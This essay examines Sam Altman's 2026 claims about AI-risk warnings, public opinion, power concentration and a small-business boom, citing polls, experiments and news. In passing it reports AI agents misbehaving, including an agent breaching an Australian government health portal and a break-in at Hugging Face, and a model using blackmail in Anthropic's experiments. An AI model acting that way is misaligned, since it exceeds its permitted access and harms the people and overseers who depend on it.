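| Personal data | 71% expect AI to make their information less secure (Gottfried and colleagues) |
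| Children | 63% of voters oppose AI friends or companions for children (Toscano and Stone) |
| Loss of control | About 60% are concerned, in various polls (Trippenbach and colleagues) |
| Own creativity | 11% say chatbots hurt it, 21% say they help (Gottfried and colleagues) |

The rows come from different questions, so differences of a few points between them aren't meaningful. People can also expect fewer jobs without being worried about it. Still, extinction and loss of control evidently worry many people who would not name them as their top worry. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as want it to protect workers. Most also want it to limit environmental harm. But "human control" is a much milder phrase than "extinction", and a poll like this lets people call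 as many things important as they like.

The low figure for creativity is about people's own use. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report by the message-testing firm Engagious, notes that the claim that AI makes people dumber was unpersuasive because users didn't think it was happening to them, though they did worry about children. Pew's February survey found a similar gap, with 40% expecting AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years but only 31% expecting it to be bad for them.

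That gap partly supports Altman's claim. People know from experience what a chatbot does for them, but they have to learn from others what it may do to society, and its builders are an obvious authority. One of Toscano and Stone's respondents wrote that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves". Altman was complaining about this reaction, though the researchers don't report how many others shared it.

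### Other countries

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed than in the United States. The warnings travelled around the world, so they probably aren't enough to explain the level of concern in the United States.

Britain is a useful comparison because people there can read the same warnings in the same language, and its government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average answer was 57. But a question about chatbots makes people think of a tool they may like,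 while Pew's question about AI in daily life could make them think of surveillance cameras or layoffs. Nobody has measured how many warnings people in each country heard.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the difference, at least where work is concerned, may also arise because European workers generally have stronger legal protection than Americans and so have less reason to fear being dismissed. They cite a 2025 Eurobarometer summary in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively. But Europeans don't trust AI companies much. In the team's own survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

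### What warnings do in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of warnings about AI from the effects of other events in 2023, because researchers randomly assign who reads them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some participants read five headlines, with the opening lines of each story, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

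Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about a quarter of readers each moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller and could be due to chance given the number of tests. In the first study, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points, but the later result was weaker.

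Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. The finding relevant to Altman's claim is that warnings of extinction make people believe in the danger a little more. The main results don't cover whether the warnings also make people like or trust AI less.

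In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. They also tested the effect of warnings about AI by giving 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained seven or eight pages of extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report on experiments in which its model used blackmail. Before and after reading, participants rated AI's effect on society on a five-point scale from mostly positive to mostly negative.

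The Doomsday readers' average rating fell from 2.25 to 1.85, a drop of 0.40 points, which is equivalent to two in five readers moving one step towards "mostly negative". The team calculated that this result was about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed people's opinions than if it had not. People who read neutral articles about AI instead became about 0.10 points more positive on average, so the two groups' changes differed by about half a point. The Doomsday readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but they became no more likely to think that AI would replace human workers.

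This is the best evidence for Altman's claim. The packet consisted largely of warnings by people who had built AI, and it included a version of the excuse he parodied. One reading-check question was how Hinton consoles himself about his part in AI, and the correct answer was that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

This experiment is limited evidence about national opinion, however. Hou and colleagues paid people to read several pages closely and tested them on the contents, whereas most Americans see these warnings in a headline or a clip. Participants gave their second rating right after reading, so some of the effect may have worn off by the next morning. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. But people outside the experiment may hear such warnings dozens of times, and nobody has measured whether the effects accumulate.

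Longer exposure can change the views of people who choose it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. They had chosen to attend and started with a median of 50%, so they did not represent the public, and the survey had no comparison group.

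### Whether good news works

Altman's remedy depends on positive messages having the opposite effect, and in one area they do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise technology that uses AI.

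Plain explanation seems to have a weaker effect. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read neutral articles about how language models work rated AI's effect on society 0.13 points higher afterwards. That increase was about a third the size of the drop among the Doomsday readers, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The way AI's benefits are described also matters. Toscano and Stone showed voters quotations from well-known people without naming the speakers. A passage by Altman about AI speeding up scientific progress and improving the quality of life drew 38% agreement and 18% disagreement. A passage by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI perhaps the best thing our civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation, split voters almost evenly, 32% to 31%. Both men praised AI, but Altman's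 passage promised something specific. Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to use moral discernment drew far more agreement than either, at 60%.

Optimistic messages did less well in focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Participants heard a script promising rapid gains in health, lifespan, food production and the economy, and didn't believe many of the claims. They weren't persuaded that AI would solve its own energy problem, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children. Engagious was looking for the best way to argue for safety rules, so its optimistic script may not have been the best possible, and it reported no figures for how participants rated the script. But the result agrees with Amodei's remark that most people find the promise of a cure for cancer deceptive, and it suggests that a company can't undo the effect of the warnings just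 by making equally dramatic promises.

### Data centres, lawsuits and escaped agents

Some of the strongest hostility to AI concerns data centers rather than extinction or job loss. Altman told TIME in August 2026, "Clearly, people hate data centers — right now, at least" (Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*). Opponents say the buildings threaten water supplies, raise the cost of living and pollute the air, all for the benefit of a few rich people.

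Voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Capital B, a news site, found that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes don't measure distrust of AI alone. A person can use ChatGPT every day and still not want a large building that uses a lot of water near their home, and people also fight wind farms and warehouses without fearing that they will cause human extinction.

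Warnings could still have made the votes more lopsided. Residents may put up with noise and higher bills for a factory that will employ their children, but they are less likely to do so for a data centre if AI companies say the technology will leave their children unemployed. This is roughly what Gavin Baker meant when he blamed Amodei for the backlash. The explanation is plausible, but no poll has tested whether people who had heard the warnings were more likely than their neighbours to vote against a data centre.

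Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to users on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The October suits came too late to affect the Pew and AP-NORC polls, but the public had been reading about such cases for more than a year.

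Those reports seem to have drawn more attention than the warnings did. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People can be frightened by something without looking it up, but if the extinction statement had been a major cause of alarm, more people would probably have searched for the topic.

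Engagious came close to a direct comparison of a warning and an incident. In its first round of focus groups, the firm used a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Both liberals and conservatives found the new script persuasive, and many were horrified. Other changes to the script and the different days the groups met may explain part of the difference. But it makes sense that people who dismiss an executive's prediction as fearmongering would take a break-in more seriously.

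Most of these participants had never heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, so it can't have affected public opinion much by the time of Altman's podcast. Later incidents had more chance to affect it. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In one case, an agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September.

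Incidents and warnings also reinforce each other. Someone who has heard that AI might escape human control will see a break-in as a sign of worse to come, while someone who hasn't may see it as ordinary hacking. This makes it impossible to say how much of the public's distrust comes from each.

### How much the warnings could explain

Polling still gives a rough upper limit on how much the warnings could have raised concern in the United States. Pew found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the warnings Altman complained about. The 2021 level was therefore about seven-tenths of the 2026 level. Unless concern would otherwise have fallen, the warnings could have added at most the other 15 percentage points, and only if ChatGPT and everything people read about it had no effect.

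The true figure is probably well below that, but it is unlikely to be zero, since warnings changed people's minds in both sets of experiments. Five to ten points seems a fair guess, which would mean that warnings account for a tenth to a fifth of the people who are now more concerned than excited. Older warnings, decades of films about killer robots, and the distrust of corporations that Amodei considers much older than AI may each have contributed to the original 37%.

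Altman's claim is strongest for young people's concerns about jobs. Concern about AI among under-30s has risen 13 points since 2023, and they increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as Amodei warned it would. But they are also having more trouble finding those jobs, and better messaging from Altman would not change that.

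## The charge that fear is used to justify taking power

Altman also objected to the warnings because, he told Senra, people who are frightened enough of AI will want to take charge of it and could end up with power over everyone else. This is a more serious accusation than bad messaging. It is also awkward for him to make, because he runs one of the few companies that could gain that power.

### Two dangers that pull against each other

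Altman described his two main worries most clearly in November 2026, on Raj Shamani's podcast. The first is loss of control. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him as saying that people might "intentionally or accidentally" hand the future to far more capable systems and be unable to take it back. The second is concentration of power, in which "one person or company or country gets way too powerful".

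The obvious way to reduce the risk of losing control of very advanced AI is to have fewer developers, but that concentrates power. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of losing control of its AI. With one developer, the risk to the world is 1%. With 50, the chance that at least one loses control is about 40%. Someone who worries only about loss of control will want very few developers, while someone who worries only about concentration of power will want as many as possible.

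The calculation favours a monopoly less than it appears to, because a lone developer with no rivals or outside critics may get careless. If its chance of losing control rises to 5%, the world is no safer than it would be with five careful developers.

Progress on alignment doesn't remove the tension either. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could make the owner extremely powerful, and a would-be dictator needs AI that he can control.

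### From fear to "dear peasants"

Altman's argument to Senra has four steps:

1. Some people are so nervous about losing control of AI that they "feel a need to protect the world".
2. They conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety".
3. A few companies therefore keep the most powerful AI and make the important decisions about it.
4. Everyone else gets cures and cheap goods in return for giving up their say.

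SiliconANGLE quotes Altman on the first two steps, and The New World quotes him most fully on the other two. He said that some people in AI were in effect offering a cure for all disease "in exchange for people giving up their autonomy and impact over the future". Under that offer, a few people would have enormous wealth and power, while the rest would "just get a pretty good everything". He called this "a terrible sales pitch".

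He then acted it out in a speech that addressed the public as "dear peasants" and promised to "bequeath upon you these gifts", among them a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment. In return, the peasants would stop complaining and let the companies "make all the decisions about the future". Altman called this a caricature, so it would be unfair to treat it as his account of what any rival had proposed. But he was serious about the reasoning behind it, which he said could justify "power seeking behavior". AI safety researchers normally use that phrase for machines that gather resources and influence because these help with almost any goal, but Altman applied it to people.

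The people in the first step see a real danger, sincerely want to protect others from it and talk themselves into taking control. Ten days after the podcast came out, Altman described a more cynical motive, in which people spread fear because they want power. He told Axios that "doomerism" was really bad when people used it "for the sake of trying to have more power, control or enforce a worldview" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

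If people spread fear to gain power, their warnings are suspect. But if they gradually come to seek power because they are afraid, their fear is honest and possibly justified, and the answer is to limit what they can do in response to it. Altman offered no evidence that people spread fear to gain power, and there is a good deal of evidence that many of those giving the warnings mean them.

Altman told Axios that "blind optimism" that ignored the risks was also bad. In mid-September, he said at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, that fears about AI power were justified, according to Constantin (2026) in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*.

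### His own promise about cancer

The New World suggested that Altman might have been mocking himself. In a 2025 blog post, he had written that "amazing things will be possible" if AI kept improving as OpenAI expected. He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth.

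Altman was mocking the terms on which a company might offer a cure for cancer. The magazine missed this objection when it called his remarks to Senra an apparent U-turn on how soon AI would deliver health breakthroughs. The parody doesn't address when AI might cure cancer or whether it can, and Altman still hoped it could. When Senra asked which use of AI interested him most, he chose scientific discovery and gave curing disease as one of his examples, according to a Chinese transcript on the news site ifeng.

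On those terms, the two pitches differ, because the blog post called for data centres without asking readers to give up any freedom for safety. It was also more tentative than The New World implied, since it said "maybe" ten gigawatts would be enough.

Still, the patient and the student in the blog post are in much the same position as the peasants, because they too receive something wonderful from a company with an enormous amount of computing power. Altman complained to Senra that the industry told people what they would get without telling them why they should have more power. His own promise about cancer had the same fault, though it lacked the demand for obedience that made the parody sinister.

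### Where the argument came from

According to The New World, the parody was believed to be a response to Amodei's post on X saying that only real cures would win back public trust. The post may explain why cancer came up, but it can't have prompted the argument, which Altman had already made in July.

In an interview released on 26 July by the YouTube channel Relentless, Altman told the host, Ti Morse, that "AI authoritarianism" was among the biggest risks from AI. He meant that a few people or companies might decide they needed to control the world. In a Chinese version by the technology news outlet Zhidongxi, he describes the central struggle of the AI era as between this authoritarianism and freedom. He proposed making AI abundant, cheap and powerful, and giving everybody access to it.

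According to the Chinese summary, he also said that every time people have traded liberty for safety, they have lost by it in the long run. This is a sensible warning about emergency powers that governments never gave back, which he may have had in mind, but it is wrong as a statement about every case. Drivers have to pass a test and hold a licence, which limits their freedom, and very few people would prefer roads without that rule. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much liberty people give up, to whom, and whether they can get it back.

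An older version of the argument was about authoritarian governments. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, traces it to a 2024 Washington Post article in which Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would build AI and spread the benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen their hold on power. He repeated this contrast before Congress. By July 2026 he was also worried about authoritarians inside the AI industry.

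Altman's 2024 argument is itself an appeal to fear. He said Americans should support companies like OpenAI because somebody worse might otherwise win. When he mimicked an AI builder for Senra, he had the builder say almost the same thing, that "bad guys" would "do it first". This doesn't make the worry about authoritarian governments foolish, but a frightening possibility can be used to justify a company's growth as easily as restrictions.

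### "Some bad things happening"

In October, Politico asked Altman how OpenAI and Anthropic differed on safety, and he said there was "a lot of daylight" between them. He said OpenAI believed "that the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for "people having the agency". He added that the "lighter touch regulatory stance" OpenAI favoured meant accepting some harm while society worked out how to cope, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026).

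The bad things Altman had in mind were hacks, scams and other misuse. He did not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control. TechSpot's opening paragraph gave the potential end of humanity as an example of what he was asking people to accept, but the article later reports that he excluded such risks.

He also returned to the argument from the podcast. Some people, he said, think AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share the gains. Stanciuc reports that he understood that view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He did not mention peasants this time, and he made the position sound like one that a thoughtful person might hold.

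Altman's general point is reasonable. Nobody could guarantee that a widely used technology will never help a swindler, and a company that tried would have to watch its customers very closely or refuse many harmless requests. But he defended accepting some misuse in return for wide access by saying that people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI, and that doesn't settle how strict the rules should be.

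Suppose, in made-up units, that AI does 1,000 units of good and 10 of harm. A rule that prevents 5 units of harm is worth having if it gives up 1 unit of good, but not if it gives up 100. Both versions of the rule start from the same hundred-to-one ratio of good to harm, so that ratio doesn't help in deciding which to adopt.

It also matters who has to accept the harms. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam is probably not the person whose business AI has made more profitable, and neither of them decided when the model was safe enough to release. Gary Marcus summed up Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". His summary is unkind and ignores the benefits to users, but it is very close to the "dear peasants" speech, in which the companies also tell the public to stop complaining.

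### What the two companies want

Amodei has said almost the opposite of the caricature. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of companies and people were making decisions about AI (Fortune, 2025). He gave this as one reason he had always supported regulation. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In his January 2026 essay, he also listed AI companies among the groups that might use AI to gain too much power.

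Anthropic's proposals have mostly applied to large developers. In July 2025 it proposed a law that would require them to publish their plans for handling severe risks and the results of their safety tests, and forbid them to lie about whether they were following those plans. Smaller companies would be exempt. After Altman's remarks to Politico, an Anthropic spokesperson again stressed that its proposed rules covered only frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

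A bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress became public later that month. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". A company trying to frighten the government into giving it control of AI would be unlikely to draft such a mild bill, although overriding state laws would have spared it some regulation.

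Altman's charge fits Anthropic's handling of its own models better. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei warned that Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity. By then, according to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic had spent two months offering a preview version only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A private company had decided, for safety reasons, who could use one of the world's most powerful models. But in June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

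OpenAI makes the same kind of decision. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't safe enough, and nobody outside the company had a vote.

The clearest difference is over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change it. In July 2026 Anthropic refused to endorse releasing open-weight models, and as of late August it had never released one. OpenAI had released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in 2025. TechRadar concluded that customers would have to choose between OpenAI's "liberty-based open models" and Anthropic's closed ones. But OpenAI also keeps its most powerful models closed, so customers who want those don't have that choice.

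| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful models | Closed | Closed |
| Open-weight models by August 2026 | Two, both from 2025 | None |
| Regulation | "Lighter touch", accepting some harm | Rules for frontier models only |
| Slowing development | Altman backed Amodei's call in September | Amodei called for it in September |

Both companies have a respectable reason for keeping their best models closed. A developer can't recall published weights, and people who download them can remove the safeguards. OpenAI can cut off a customer who is using ChatGPT to plan an attack, but it couldn't cut off someone running their own copy of Astra. But this is an argument for trading some liberty for safety.

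Altman's remedy of putting AI in everybody's hands could mean letting everybody use it or letting everybody control it, and OpenAI mainly lets people use it. A billion people use ChatGPT, but OpenAI sets its price, decides what it will refuse to do and can withdraw a model that somebody's business depends on. Wide use does spread some power, because a person with a good AI adviser can take on a landlord or an insurer more easily, but it does little to reduce the power of the company that supplies the adviser.

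In *‘Having Their Say’ in AI* (2026), the investor and blogger Michael Parekh writes that the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is real but "far narrower than the rhetoric suggests". He points out that hardly anyone would disagree with Altman that a single lab should not hold the most powerful AI. He thinks Altman had a good commercial reason to make the two companies sound different, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and Altman expected to meet many of the same investors.

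### Testing the argument

A person can want power and still be right about the danger. A locksmith profits from fear of burglars, but people can check crime figures to find out whether burglaries are rising. Altman's charge is a good reason to check claims about loss of control against evidence from people with nothing to gain. It can't show that the claims are false, and Altman himself worries about loss of control.

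Whether safety rules concentrate power depends on what they require and whom they cover. A rule that cost every AI developer $5 million a year would take 0.025% of a company's revenue if it had $20 billion, but 25% if it had $20 million. The smaller company might have to close or sell itself to the larger one. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been criticized for supporting some regulation, because it could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

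If the rule exempts small developers, the start-up pays nothing, which is the point of Anthropic's limit to frontier models. A new company that tried to build a frontier model would still have to pay. But other rules take power away from the leading companies. A law that makes them publish their test results gives outsiders information that only the companies had, and one that protects employees who report dangerous shortcuts makes those shortcuts harder for executives to hide. These rules help against both of Altman's dangers, because they make it harder for a company to conceal a model that is slipping out of its control or to misuse one it does control.

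David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the much-disliked offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's comparison fits poorly with Altman's charge that fear is used to justify taking power, because the DMV licenses almost everybody who can drive and gives no carmaker political power. An office that approved the products of three or four AI companies would be easier for those companies to influence. Among approval systems, the licensing agency that Altman himself asked the Senate for in 2023 would have come closest to this.

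Altman accepts some government involvement in AI, although TechRadar took his remarks to Senra to mean that governments should not regulate it. He told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. He had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony, but it had not. In the meantime, the Trump administration had reviewed Astra before its release under a voluntary arrangement that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman said of the review, "We of course did it".

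The White House doesn't plan to publish the rules for these reviews, which, as Axios points out, leaves the public and companies outside the process knowing little about them. So even with lighter regulation, a handful of companies and one administration make decisions about AI in private. A law that Congress debated in public would give everyone else more say.

Altman has also said that governments should be more powerful than companies, which is a fair answer to the worry about a single lab. A Gizmodo writer asked which government he had in mind. OpenAI executives have given Trump millions of dollars, and the writer doubted that they would defer in the same way to a Democratic president. Nobody can test that yet, but the objection shows why moving power from companies to the state isn't enough, and Altman's own definition of the danger includes a country becoming too powerful.

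Finally, power over AI could become concentrated even if nobody were afraid of it. Altman told Morse that the main limits on OpenAI's growth were chips and then electricity. He told Senra that the industry's computing build-out was becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. Very few companies can pay for that. If three or four of them end up controlling AI, the cost of data centres will probably have contributed more than warnings about extinction. Altman's argument about frightened people leaves out that cause.

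## The alternative pitch: freedom and small businesses

Altman gave Senra an example of what the industry should have been telling people. He predicted that AI would soon bring "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses" there had ever been, SiliconANGLE reported. According to Huxiu, he argued that founding a small company used to take a lot of privilege, luck and resources, and that AI was making it easier. *We are about to see the greatest boom* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he thought AI would help most with financing and technical skills.

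The example fits his complaint about promises of free money, because a business owner makes decisions instead of only receiving a basic income. The example is also a reply to the warning about job loss, since people who lose their jobs could work for themselves.

### What AI makes cheaper

Altman explained the mechanism two weeks later in an interview with Axios (2026). As a startup investor, he used to find the "idea guy" ridiculous, because that person had a business idea but needed somebody else to build it. He compared this to having a great idea for a song and needing "that guy with the guitar" to make it. He said GPT-6 Astra now gives anyone who wants a company "genius-level employees in every area of expertise".

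Altman had met a man who used an earlier model to write software for a very niche task in one industry, then sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. If each of them pays that much, sales come to $300,000 a year. Altman said the software would once have cost millions of dollars in engineers' wages. At $2 million, recovering the cost would have taken nearly seven years of sales, so it would not have been worth building. If the man spent $5,000 on AI instead, he recovered it in the first week or so. Altman claims more generally that many products for very small markets have just become worth making.

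Software is only one of the costs of starting a business. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) lists the people a founder used to pay: a developer for the website, a freelancer for the text, an agency for the advertisements, and a part-timer to answer the phone and keep the books. AI can now produce a first draft of all that work for a monthly subscription, but other costs hardly change.

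| Cost of starting | What AI can take over | What the founder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software and design | Most of the writing and drawing | Someone to take responsibility when it fails |
| Legal and office work | Draft contracts, routine forms, bookkeeping | Licences, insurance, advice on expensive decisions |
| First employees | Much of the desk work | People for physical work and many personal services |
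| Premises and equipment | Comparing prices and planning | The rent, the van, the oven |
| Finding customers | Advertisements and sales emails | Customers willing to trust a new firm |
| The founder's own living costs | Nothing | Savings, a second job or a supportive family |

How much a founder saves therefore depends on the trade. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) recorded 531,423 applications to start businesses that month. Only 12,999 were in the information industry, which includes software publishing, while about 112,000 were in construction, transport and warehousing, or hotels and restaurants. AI can help a roofer by writing quotes and chasing invoices, but the roofer still has to buy a truck and find a helper.

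The last row of the table matters most for Altman's point about privilege. He said founders tended to be "solidly upper-middle class" and have loving parents (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, 2019). Parents like that can pay for a developer and let a founder live at home for a year without a salary. AI replaces the developer but not the family's support, so it probably helps people with some savings and no technical friends a great deal, and people with no savings much less.

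### When everyone has the same employees

Cheap software also helps a founder's competitors. If one person can build a scheduling tool for dental laboratories in a month, so can ten others, and the price may fall from $500 to $50. The laboratories could even ask ChatGPT to make their own version. Any of these changes could hurt the business of Altman's man with 50 customers.

Economic inertia, which Altman had been grateful for earlier in the same interview, is another problem for new firms. It protects jobs at established companies by keeping their customers loyal, but a new firm has to win those customers. If Altman is right about inertia, his boom should arrive slowly, and many of the new businesses will fail while waiting for people to change their habits. Tiny markets with no existing supplier avoid this problem, which may be why all his examples come from them.

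Axios added its own caution that most people are "doers, not dreamers", without the time or the AI skills to launch a company on the side. In its experience, AI makes a real difference to a very small percentage of people, who already come up with ideas and are in a position to act on them. A boom is still possible, because the number of founders would double if their share of adults rose from 1% to 2%, but even a record boom could change little for almost everyone else.

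### OpenAI as the supplier

OpenAI would sell to these founders. In April 2026, Altman told Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, that he thought of OpenAI as "a new utility". According to Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, he wanted to sell AI by the meter to companies that would build products on it. He would be happy with permanently low margins as long as the business was huge and growing fast. He admired Stripe because it earns more when its customers do.

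He described this to Senra as being a platform company. Each person would have a single AI assistant for everything, and anyone could build on the same models through an API, which lets a company's software use them for a fee based on usage. OpenAI would sell AI "at every point on the cost curve", as The AI Corner quotes him, from expensive models for scientific discovery to cheap ones for routine work. In Huxiu's paraphrase, he hoped that 100 million new businesses and 8 billion people would use it.

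He gave no date for the 100 million. At October's rate, Americans would need more than 16 years to file that many applications, though he presumably meant the whole world. His forecast of a small-business boom is also a forecast of sales for OpenAI, which would collect $60 billion a year if 100 million firms each paid it a modest $50 a month. Duprey notes that a business that never hires anyone still pays for its tools every month, so software companies gain from the rise in applications even if workers don't.

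Altman's commercial interest partly aligns with the founders'. A supplier that depends on sales volume benefits when its customers survive, and he told the podcast Invest Like the Best in July that OpenAI did not want to swallow every startup, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He made the same promise to Senra. But in 2024 he had warned startups on the 20VC podcast that if they built their business on fixing the weaknesses of current models, "we're going to steamroll you". He repeated the advice more gently to Collison, saying that a company should be glad when the models improve, and that if it is secretly hoping they won't, the next release will probably replace its product.

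That is good advice, though a founder may find it hard to follow. The man with 50 customers sells software that ChatGPT could not have made for them two years ago. He is making up for a shortcoming that better models will fix, and OpenAI could take his business without deciding to compete with him.

### Freedom with one supplier

Someone who leaves an employer to start a business no longer has a boss, but if all her "employees" are one company's model, she depends on a supplier that can raise the cost of her entire staff overnight. OpenAI has experienced this kind of dependence on a small scale. In an October interview, printed as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman recalled that Codex had once gone down inside the company. His interviewer joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "I mean, not all the way," Altman replied, but he said it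 had made people wonder, "what if you couldn't?"

OpenAI's engineers could still write code by hand that day. Altman now says he wants to fund founders who understand their users deeply and "can't code at all". In the same situation, such a founder couldn't repair her product, and her bookkeeping and customer service might stop at the same time.

Altman's answer is that customers can leave. He told Collison that switching costs in AI are low and will fall further, because people can tell an agent to handle the move. He pointed to the many programmers who had recently switched from a competitor's coding tool to OpenAI's. Founders can also run open-weight models on their own machines. SiliconANGLE reports that the Chinese ones are far cheaper to run than the leading American models.

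This answer is strong for a founder who uses AI to write code, since the code works just as well after she changes supplier, but it is weaker for the kind of company Altman admires most. He told Collison that the most effective small firms were "uncomfortably permissive" with their data, recording meetings and letting AI read every message and email, though he stopped short of recommending this. An assistant that has read three years of a firm's correspondence can draw on details such as which customers pay late and what the founder promised them. A new assistant starts without that information, and whether she can transfer it depends on what the old supplier lets her export.

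A shopkeeper also depends on her electricity company without being unfree, but in many places a regulator limits what the company may charge and when it may cut someone off. Altman wants OpenAI to be like a utility but favours light regulation, so for now its customers would have to rely on competition among a few suppliers. That competition offers some protection because it lets a founder choose which supplier's rules to accept, but this is less than the say over the future that Altman wants people to have.

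### What the business applications show

The most recent evidence is the Census Bureau's count of applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number people commonly request when setting up a business. The count leaves out applications for purposes such as estates and trusts. An application shows that somebody intends to start a business, but that business may never sell anything.

The boom is real on this measure. The figures below come from Duprey, except the November 2025 figure, which is from the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025), and the June 2026 figure, which is from the June release. All are seasonally adjusted, except possibly the 2018–19 average.

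| Month | Applications |
|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2018–19 | 292,344 |
| January 2025 | 385,555 |
| September 2025 | 513,819 |
| November 2025 | 535,041 |
| June 2026 | 531,423 |
| July 2026 | 575,501 |
| October 2026 | 501,609 |

Much of the growth happened too early for AI to have caused it. Axios dates the start of the boom to the Covid-19 pandemic, and The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* says this was years before chatbots were usable. The article says that AI may have extended the trend, but that the filings don't show it. By January 2025 applications were already 32% above their pre-pandemic average, and that increase makes up nearly half of the total rise through October 2026.

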